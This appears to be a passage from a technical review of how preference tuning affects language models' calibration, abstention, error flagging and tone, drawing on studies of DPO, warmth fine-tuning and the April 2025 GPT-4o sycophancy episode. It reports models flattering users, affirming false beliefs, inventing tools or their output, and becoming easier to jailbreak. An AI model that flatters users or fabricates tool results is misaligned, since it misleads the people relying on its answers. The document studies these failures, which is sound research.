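Xie and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on questions from seven benchmarks covering reading, news topics, common sense, trivia and school maths. They used SFT for one, DPO with a beta of 0.05 for another, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) for the third. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt.

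They took confidence from the model's probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total for all the options. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and divided the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". These are the averages over the seven benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
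|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The results only partly support the theory. ECE improved under both GRPO and DPO, and AUROC fell only under DPO, although according to the paper's summary both methods made the model's confidence less reliable.

Even that fall came almost entirely from one benchmark, the school maths set GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average across the other six was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after it. The tuned model got only about 80 of the GSM8K test problems wrong, so the drop depends on few errors. The pairs for maths and trivia answers were also unusual because the rejected answer was an empty string. Such pairs teach a model to prefer any answer to none, but teach it little about uncertainty.

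Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE under DPO to higher accuracy, because when a model is nearly always certain, getting more answers right narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. This explanation fits the multiple-choice tasks but not trivia without supporting documents, where ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy slipped from 54.2% to 53.3%.

The confidence bins for trivia suggest a different cause. Before DPO, the model was almost certain of its answers even in bins where only 34% and 45% were right. After DPO, its average confidence was close to zero in a bin where 27% were right and 0.29 in one where 42% were right. The model still jumped from near-certain "No" to near-certain "Yes", but at a point that better matched its accuracy. The training data supplied some of the information that the loss lacks, because it included pairs that ranked a correct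 verdict on the model's own answer above an incorrect one.

The comparison between SFT and DPO is the best evidence for the theory. Both used the same chosen answers, and the ECE was 0.034 after SFT and 0.117 after DPO. But the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, which probably makes SFT look better than it is. The released model had also been through GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show what DPO does to a model straight after SFT.

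All-or-nothing confidence is a practical problem. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few confidences lay in between. With the SFT model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, and looking up 58% of questions captured 95% of the possible gain in accuracy. Xie and colleagues didn't test the DPO model in this system, but its confidences bunch at the extremes in the same way.

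### Why preference data favour confident wording

The probabilities follow from arithmetic, but the confidence a model expresses in words depends on which answers are preferred in comparisons. Most of the direct evidence predates 2025 and concerns older models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that calibration got worse during post-training. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues examined preference datasets and found that human raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. The same year, Leng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that claimed high confidence, regardless of quality. These results explain how a profile could come to hedge less, but they don't establish how strong the bias is in the data developers use now.

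A more recent explanation, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount from Kalai and colleagues (2025), is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing can therefore raise a score but not lower it, so a developer who selects training data or checkpoints by benchmark score will tend to select against abstention.

Adding a reward for good calibration may not be enough if something else still rewards sounding sure. Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of being right and states a confidence of $r$. Let its reward be the negative squared gap between the two, plus a bonus that grows with stated confidence:

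$$-(r-p)^2 + w\,r$$

This is highest at $r = p + w/2$. If $w = 0.2$, a model that is right 70% of the time scores highest by claiming 80% confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) proves a more general version of this result for AI agents that may act without human approval if they report enough confidence. Its setting is reinforcement learning, but labellers who like confident answers create a similar bonus in preference data.

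### A study of error flagging

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) measured whether a model catches its own mistakes when someone asks it to check, a test closer to ordinary use. They sampled up to five solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 2,000 GSM8K training problems, looking for both a right and a wrong one, and built two sets of pairs.

Each "forward" pair had a correct solution as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. In the "backward" pairs, the model had to check a proposed answer and conclude with PASS or FAIL, and the preferred response was the one with the correct verdict. A separate LoRA adapter was trained on each set for one pass of about 119 steps, with a beta of 0.1.

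During testing, the model first solved a problem. A second prompt then gave it the problem and its answer and asked it to verify the answer step by step. The counts in this table follow from the percentages and sample sizes in the paper:

| Model | Accuracy | Own errors flagged | Right answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% of 350 | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 13.4% (39 of 291) |
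| After forward DPO | 86.6% of 350 | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 10.2% (31 of 303) |
| After backward DPO | 83.6% of 250 | 46.3% (19 of 41) | 4.3% (9 of 209) |

The share of errors that the model flagged fell by more than 20 points in both runs. Surprisingly, this includes the backward run, which trained the model to give correct verdicts. But each percentage is based on about 40 to 60 errors, so each fall has a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way. The flagging rate probably did fall, but the drop could be anywhere from a few points to about 40.

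The backward run gave fewer FAIL verdicts than the original model, but a larger share of them were correct (last column), at 68% compared with 51% before training. Its threshold for saying FAIL had risen, but it was no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That explanation doesn't fit the forward run, where only 40% of FAIL verdicts were correct. Discarding a third of the original model's FAIL verdicts at random would give about the same result, with 45% of errors flagged and 9% of right answers wrongly flagged.

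Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest three explanations for the fall. DPO may reduce the variety of a model's outputs and raise its confidence in those that remain. The model may instead learn to be confident in general from the chosen answers, which the training treats as correct. A low sampling temperature, which makes outputs less random, may also have amplified the effect. Temperature alone can't explain the fall if they tested every model at the same setting, as they appear to have done. They leave open whether the fall is a basic property of preference optimisation or came from their setup.

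Two other explanations are possible. If most of the correct verdicts in the backward pairs were PASS, training would have pushed the model towards PASS whatever the problem, but the paper doesn't report how many were. The forward model also made 12 fewer errors than the original, and the ones it stopped making may have been the easiest to catch. This can't be the full explanation, because even if the original model had flagged all 12, it would still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%.

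### Pairs that differ only in confidence

DPO can also teach a model to express doubt when doubt is warranted. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to break a long answer into separate factual claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. SFT taught the format, and reinforcement learning then made the claims relevant and checkable. After that, they applied DPO to pairs designed to change only the confidence.

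Each pair started with four sampled answers to a prompt, and the one with the worst Brier score became the rejected answer. An automatic checker had compared its claims with evidence from the web. A larger model then rewrote the answer's confidence and the reasoning behind it, aiming for above 0.8 if the evidence supported a claim, about 0.5 if it was inconclusive and near 0 if there was no support. This rewritten version became the chosen answer. Since both answers make the same claims, the training signal comes mostly from the difference in confidence.

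These are the results just before and just after the DPO stage, on hallucination-prone questions (FactBench) and on requests for biographies:

| Measure | FactBench | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of claims | 78.1% → 82.5% | 49.2% → 64.7% |
| ECE | 0.157 → 0.159 | 0.438 → 0.195 |
| Brier score | 0.200 → 0.214 | 0.446 → 0.266 |
| AUROC | 0.605 → 0.648 | 0.618 → 0.688 |

On biographies, every measure improved. On FactBench, the model got better at ranking its claims, but its confidence was no closer to its accuracy and the Brier score got slightly worse. Liu and Wang give AUROC the most weight because a model can get a good ECE by assigning every claim the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. That is a fair reason to add AUROC, but users who read "0.9" next to a claim also need about 90% of such claims to be true. In their discussion, Liu and Wang also credit the DPO stage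 with raising AUROC on FactBench from 0.563, but that is the figure before the reinforcement learning stage. DPO itself raised it from 0.605.

Liu and Wang also tried to train calibration with reinforcement learning by adding a Brier term, which DPO lacks, to the reward. On FactBench, this gave a lower AUROC than DPO (0.602 against 0.648) but a slightly better ECE (0.136) and Brier score (0.197). They attribute the weak AUROC to sampled answers making different claims, which means that differences in reward mostly reflect which answer got more facts right. When they trained for accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9. A calibration term doesn't help much when other differences between answers outweigh it, and well-matched pairs remove those differences.

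The finished system then leaves out claims with a confidence below 0.8, which removes errors but also makes answers less useful by removing some correct facts. Raising the threshold makes answers more accurate and less complete. Liu and Wang report that the full system, which includes a further round of training for accuracy, still covers about as many of the expected facts as the original model. The filter may also explain part of the gain in accuracy, since the DPO pairs gave the model no new facts. Building the pairs also takes a lot of work, because every claim needs checking against outside evidence.

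### Pairs that reward admitting a gap

Two other studies trained models to abstain. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied models that can call outside tools, such as a weather service. It tested them on queries they couldn't answer without a particular tool, which was withheld, so they should have said they couldn't help. With no tools available, a model trained to use tools through reinforcement learning invented a tool or its output in 90.2% of cases. When the only tool available was irrelevant, it failed in 100% of cases.

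The researchers then ran DPO with two kinds of preference pair. In the first, the tool was missing, and admitting this was preferred to inventing the tool. In the second, which was meant to stop the model from becoming passive, the tool was available, and using it was preferred to an evasive refusal.

| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
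| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reduced inventions with no tool by more than a third, but it also lost nearly half of the task-score gain from reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which one set of DPO pairs on one model cannot show. DPO did slightly better than sending about half of the requests to the model from before reinforcement learning, which would give the same task score of 0.34 but failure rates of about 64% and 78%.

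In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs based on which questions the model could answer reliably. They asked LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, each question ten times. If it was right at least 70% of the time, they labeled the question as known and marked the correct answer as preferred over "I don't know". Otherwise, they labeled it as unknown and marked "I don't know" as preferred over the model's most confident wrong answer. About 60% of the questions were known and 40% unknown.

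They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with SFT on the chosen answers and then with three preference methods: DPO and ORPO, which appear in section 2, and CPO (contrastive preference optimisation), which has no reference model and also keeps the chosen answers likely. Half of the table shows results from plain questions, and the other half from questions with two examples and an instruction to admit ignorance. All figures are percentages of the whole test set, so perfect abstention would score 40.

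| Training | Right answers, plain | Justified "I don't know", plain | Right answers, instructed | Justified "I don't know", instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 45.5 | 12.4 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 42.8 | 24.5 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 40.0 | 26.5 |

The paper's main result is that CPO with the instruction raised truthful responses, meaning right answers plus justified abstentions, from 57.9% to 67.3%. DPO reached 63.1%. Of the four trained versions, the DPO model abstained least but kept the most right answers. SFT taught abstention best, but its share of right answers fell by 11 points on plain questions and 18 with the instruction.

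DPO started from the SFT model and undid most of the abstention SFT had taught, cutting it from 32.7% to 5.5% on plain questions. One likely reason is that "I don't know" was always the same phrase and was rejected more often than chosen. It was the rejected answer in about 60% of pairs and the chosen answer in 40%, so training made it less likely overall. CPO and ORPO trained on the same pairs but also reward the chosen answers directly, which may be why they kept more of the abstention.

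The instruction alone raised the untrained model's abstention rate from 1.8% to 12.4%, with almost no loss of correct answers. This is a better result than DPO achieved without the instruction, and it takes far fewer resources. A one-line instruction barely worked in the tool study, so developers can't rely on this approach, but it is worth trying before building any preference pairs.

To check whether the model had learned more than a stock reply, Song and colleagues also measured how likely it was to say "I don't know" to known and unknown questions. Before training, the average log-probability per token was −0.88 for known questions and −0.80 for unknown ones. After ORPO, it was −0.76 and −0.63. The gap widened from 0.08 to 0.13, which suggests that the model had become somewhat better at recognising what it doesn't know. But the phrase also became more likely for known questions, and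 the DPO model abstained slightly less often than the untrained one on blurred photographs.

### When to blame the loss and when the data

Extreme probabilities come mainly from the loss function. At a low beta, DPO exaggerates even a perfectly recorded preference, and Xie and colleagues got much better calibration from SFT on the same chosen answers. A developer can often repair this damage after training by rescaling the model's confidences, for example so that 0.99 becomes 0.8. This doesn't change AUROC as long as the confidences stay in the same order. If AUROC has fallen, the model's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones less well, and rescaling can't restore the lost separation.

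Stated doubt and abstention depend more on the data. DPO makes the preferred wording more likely, whether it is a firm claim or an admission of ignorance. If labellers reject hedged answers even when the hedge is warranted, the profile will train hedging away, and a different loss is unlikely to prevent it. The loss still affects how much the behaviour changes, as the difference between DPO and ORPO on Song and colleagues' pairs shows. Calibration can also worsen without any change in confidence if tuning makes a model less accurate, as tuning for warmth can.

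The fall in error flagging could have either cause. A developer who sees a similar fall can train another copy by SFT on the chosen answers alone, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy. If that copy also stops flagging its errors, the chosen answers are probably the cause. If only the DPO model stops, the cause is either the loss or the rejected answers. Rerunning DPO on pairs whose two answers express the same amount of doubt would help distinguish the two.

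## What preference tuning does to tone

Models easily learn habits of style from preference pairs, but it is hard to change their tone without changing other behavior. Researchers who trained models to sound warmer found that the models also made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong.

### How tone gets into the pairs

Sometimes a developer deliberately builds a tone into the preference data, as in the Good Vibes tutorial. The tone can also come from whoever wrote the answers, as in Olmo 3, where different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers. Labellers' tastes can also affect it, and users who press a thumbs-up button may be rewarding how an answer made them feel.

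A mild preference in the training data can have a large effect on the tuned model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. When only one answer in a pair used list-style formatting, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Section 2's formula gives a rough idea of what DPO could make of this. If the labels favour a feature with probability $p$ and everything else about the answers is equal, the ideal tuned model satisfies

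$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If a model uses lists in 10% of its answers and beta is 0.1, the preference for lists multiplies the odds of using them by about 600, so the model would use them in 98.5% of its answers. The much weaker preference for jargon would raise its use from 10% to about 39%. Real training doesn't reach exactly this optimum, and the answers with lists may have been better in other ways.

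### Five surface features

Many developers use a reward model or a chat model to label preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether such models overvalue five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For a question about the benefits of exercise, the sycophantic answer praises the user for an insightful question, and the vague one says that exercise supports health and improves well-being.

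Ordinary answers differ in many ways, so the researchers made pairs that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both answers had the traces that rewriting leaves.

The study used pairs for 100 questions per feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The study tested four reward models trained on Skywork data and three commercial chat models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

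On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed with it on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon. A strong preference was not always a mistake. The models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs.

People favoured the sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, and reward models favoured it about as often. The commercial judges favoured it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who uses a chat model to label pairs may therefore get a more flattering profile than human labellers would have produced.

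A disagreement rate of 39.4% can arise without any bias towards flattery. Two judges who each pick the flattering answer half the time, for unrelated reasons, will disagree on half the pairs. The human preference rates also have a margin of error of about ten points either way, because there were only 100 pairs per feature. The correlations are more informative. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences, but this understates the problem, because the models tended to favour the features and people slightly disliked them.

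To correct this, they created new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to show it strongly, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. Retraining the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary ones cut their average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

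Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already scored structure about as highly as people did and flattery slightly lower, so the correction made them score both too low. Developers should check whether a bias exists before training against it.

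The same rewritten pairs could be used in a DPO dataset, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not tune any chat models, so the effect on what a model writes is unknown. The counselling study's pilot run gives some reason to doubt that the pairs would change it, because scripted bad answers in that run taught the model to rank answer pairs without changing its replies.

### Training five models to sound warm

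Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) at the Oxford Internet Institute trained warmer versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, is the most thorough study of tone and accuracy.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 model responses. GPT-4o rewrote each response to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts, and the researchers compared 50 random rewrites with the originals. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces the rewriting instructions, which call for empathy, reassurance, an inclusive "we" and the style of a trusted friend, and forbid emojis and large increases in length.

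The researchers then used SFT to train the models on the warm responses. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a small language model to measure how much more likely each output was to follow a phrase like "My friend said" than one like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new outputs warmer. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers used the models from the end of the second pass.

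The researchers tested the original and warm models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and MedQA (medicine), and on 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Including the variations described below, they analysed 439,792 observations. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

Warm models made more errors on every task. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for model and task. This is a large increase because the original models were wrong in only 4% to 35% of cases, depending on the task. Relative to those original rates, errors rose by an average of 60.3% across tasks. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce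 accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response" and treated the idea as a possibility.

The abstract gives a bigger range, 10 to 30 percentage points. None of the four task averages falls inside it, so the range presumably describes particular models under particular conditions. The university's press release, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), gives the top of that range as "up to 30% less accurate", which is a different measure. If a model's error rate rises by 30 percentage points, from 20% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, which makes it 37.5% less accurate.

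### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence of personal context to each question. In it, the user mentioned a mood, expressed closeness to the model, deferred to it, talked down to it, or said how much depended on the answer. Separately, the researchers added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user added | Extra errors in warm models, in percentage points |
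|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| How much was at stake | 7.42 |
| A remark about the relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Users' sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models by 60%, but anger and happiness made no reliable difference. In one of the paper's examples, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and then agrees with the user.

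Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models were about 40% more likely, in relative terms, than the originals to affirm a false belief. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief, and about seven points higher when the user didn't. Around four points of the gap therefore reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user, and the rest reflects a general loss of accuracy.

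### Was it the warmth?

Fine-tuning on any data can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether something other than warmth explained the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU (broad knowledge) and GSM8K (math), except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also wrote shorter answers (734 characters versus 877), and shorter answers had slightly more errors. Controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

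In the most important check, the researchers rewrote the same responses in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style and trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them to produce "cold" models. The cold models' error rates ranged from three points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They were lower than the warm models' in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. The conversations and the training method were therefore not enough to cause the warm models' higher error rates, although cold answers are also more direct than warm ones, which may itself help accuracy.

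Warmth in this study also covers more than a friendly manner. The rewriting instructions include "acknowledging and validating their feelings", and a model that has learned to validate feelings could plausibly start validating beliefs too. A profile that trained only a relaxed and chatty style might do less harm. Another limitation is that Ibrahim and colleagues excluded answers in which a model declined or admitted that it didn't know, except on the disinformation questions. If warmth made a model less willing to admit ignorance, some of the extra errors would be on questions where it had previously said it didn't know.

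Refusal of harmful requests on AdvBench stayed about the same, which suggests that warmth does not affect H. However, Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth fine-tuning makes models easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into giving harmful help. Both findings could be true if warm models still refuse blunt requests but give in more easily to disguised or insistent ones. Cheung and Yang's remedy is to change the fine-tuning data so that disagreeable users receive warm but calming replies. Ordinary warm data may seldom show a model being kind to someone without going along with them.

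### What the warmth study implies for DPO

All five warm models were trained with SFT, so the study did not measure the effect of DPO. But the link between warmth and error probably isn't specific to SFT. When the researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of changing the weights, they found similar but smaller and less consistent errors. When false beliefs were present, performance fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the link from human conversation, or from raters who rewarded warmth over correctness. If it came from raters, preference tuning would be one of its causes.

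The effect could be larger or smaller with DPO than with SFT. SFT trains a model on every word of the warm answer, while DPO on a warm answer and its neutral original would train mostly on the differences between them. If the two versions contain the same facts, that might protect accuracy. But DPO at a low beta exaggerates small differences, and in Olmo 3 it increased sycophancy more than SFT on the same chosen answers did.

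A direct test would pair the warm and cold rewrites of each response, run DPO with the warm rewrite as the chosen response, then repeat the run with the labels swapped. If errors rose in the first run and fell in the second, warmth would be the likely cause under DPO too.

### DPO on emotion and personality

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, did use DPO to change how a model expresses itself, and compared it with SFT and prompting. They tried to make four models write with a given emotion, such as joy, anger or guilt. GPT-4o judged whether the model's open-ended writing conveyed the right emotion and scored its fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. In a separate multiple-choice test, the model had to pick its current emotion from a list. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

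| Method | Right emotion in open-ended writing | Right emotion in multiple choice | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with instructions only | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

DPO ranked last on nearly every measure. More DPO training changed the results unpredictably and consistently made the writing worse, whereas more SFT training strengthened the emotion fairly smoothly. The other three models showed the same general pattern.

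The comparison is not a fair test of the two losses, because each row shows a representative strong run for its method and the training data differ. The SFT run used everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone. The DPO run used human-written text that annotators had labelled by emotion, so its chosen and rejected texts probably differed in subject as well as emotion, which gave DPO a great deal to learn besides tone. The result is a good reason to try a prompt before building a tone profile, but it is weaker evidence against DPO on well-matched pairs.

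The researchers also tried to make models more or less extraverted using SFT or DPO. This strongly shifted the models' answers to a personality questionnaire, but had much less effect on their responses to described situations and their writing style. A developer who checks a new persona by asking the model to describe itself could easily conclude that the tuning had worked when users would barely notice it.

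Some of the side effects bear on the Oxford findings. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues added a direction for joy to the model's internal activations, jailbreaks succeeded more often and refusals became rarer. Adding either joy or anger made the model less likely to correct false information in a question. The jailbreak effect also appeared with prompting, but they do not report the same test for DPO. The anger result complicates the idea that warmth is the cause, because any strong emotion might make a model worse at correcting people. The Oxford control can't rule this out, since its cold models were emotionally neutral.

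### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of tone tuning was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 to make the model's default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". Users soon posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote. One person on Reddit described it supporting their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI had restored an earlier version by 29 April, within about a week of the update.

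According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company teaches its models partly from user signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that in the GPT-4o update it "focused too much on short-term feedback", and that as a result the model drifted towards supportive but insincere answers.

A thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one answer at one moment. It can't show whether that person later regretted following the advice or grew tired of constant praise. Participants' ratings in *PRISM-X* also rewarded sycophancy. Ratings of single answers are closer to the data KTO uses than to DPO's pairs, and OpenAI did not name the training algorithm. The episode is therefore evidence about preference signals in general and can't be attributed to DPO.

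In its statement, OpenAI did not list the tests that the update had passed, but it admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which a test of single replies would miss. The remedies also indicate where the gaps were. OpenAI said it would let more users test models before release, give long-term satisfaction more weight, extend its evaluations, and revise its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

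Many users had liked GPT-4o's tone. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé "trop robotique"* (2026), they complained that its replacement, GPT-5, was robotic, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for some months before retiring it for good in February 2026.

### Sycophancy in deployed models

Newer models seem to flatter less, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, a figure that Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* takes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2026. The article also mentions outside research. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce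 possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

Models were still sycophantic in early 2026. A Stanford study published in *Science* that March covered 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the models sided with people in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did (again, a relative figure). The 2,400 participants came away more convinced that they were right, and they preferred the flattering answers, which is a problem for any developer who trains on user ratings.

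Companies keep adjusting tone, and their updates often change refusals and expressions of uncertainty too. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to sound less "cringe", and the same update cut needless refusals and caveats, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut 'cringe' replies and improve answer quality*. OpenAI reported that factual errors fell by 26.8% when the model used the web and by 19.7% when it didn't. Fewer caveats can mean better writing or misplaced confidence, and an error rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

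An update on 29 October 2026 changed GPT-6 Luna, the model that free and Go users of ChatGPT had been receiving since 8 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On the Plus and Pro plans, it affects only the fallback model that people get after using up their quota. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI wanted more concise answers with less excessive flattery, such as the "Great question!" that had opened many replies. On the same day, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave.

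OpenAI's technical report on the update shows more factual errors than in the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than in GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Infobae notes that the report gives these error rates only in a chart. It does print scores for health questions, which are also OpenAI's own measurements:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
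| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version's MentalHealthBench score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the older version's score has a similar standard error, the three-point drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so the drop is probably real.

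This may not contradict the Oxford study, in which colder models were at least as accurate as the originals. The October update changed length as well as flattery, and nobody has separated the two effects. In the Oxford data, each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors. If that held for GPT-6 Luna, answers 391 characters shorter would have about 1.3 points more errors. This is only a rough guide, because the models and questions differ. Neither Infobae nor Tom's Guide reports what kind of training produced the update, which may also have included other changes.

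Users can see that the answers are shorter, but the benefit is harder to assess because no published figure shows how much less the model flatters them. Infobae cites a criticism by Mixed, a site that covers AI, that OpenAI's release note includes no sample conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery.

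## How to test a profile before release

A developer has to test refusals, uncertainty and tone for every profile, whichever of them it is meant to change, to catch side effects like the fall in GPT-6 Luna's health scores.

### Comparing the model with itself

The test compares the model just before and just after preference tuning. Both versions answer the same prompts with the same system prompt, sampling temperature and length limit, and the same judge marks all the answers. Scores from before tuning can't replace scores from after it, because two branches of one model in section 4 refused about equally often before DPO, but their refusal rates then fell by different amounts.

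A length limit can cut off a refusal or warning that comes late in an answer, and tuning often changes how long answers are. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) therefore lists, for each training seed, how many answers reached the 200-token limit.

Suppose the original and tuned models each receive 1,000 harmless prompts. The original refuses 120 and the tuned model refuses 150, so B, the share of harmless prompts refused, rises from 12% to 15%.

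| | Tuned model answers | Tuned model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 830 | 50 |
| Original refuses | 20 | 100 |

Only the 70 prompts with a changed outcome affect the size of the rise. If $b$ prompts are newly refused and $c$ newly answered out of $n$, the rise $d$ and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The rise is 3 points and the standard error is 0.83 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, so B has very probably risen on prompts of this kind.

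If the tester treated the two runs as independent samples instead of paired ones, the standard error would be 1.53 points and the interval would run from about 0 to 6, barely ruling out no change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pairing helps because models tend to do well or badly on the same questions, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared variation.

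The formula assumes the prompts are independent, but five rewordings of one question are related. Miller groups related questions when calculating the standard error. On one reading-comprehension test, grouping made the standard error three times as large.

### Changes that tuning did not cause

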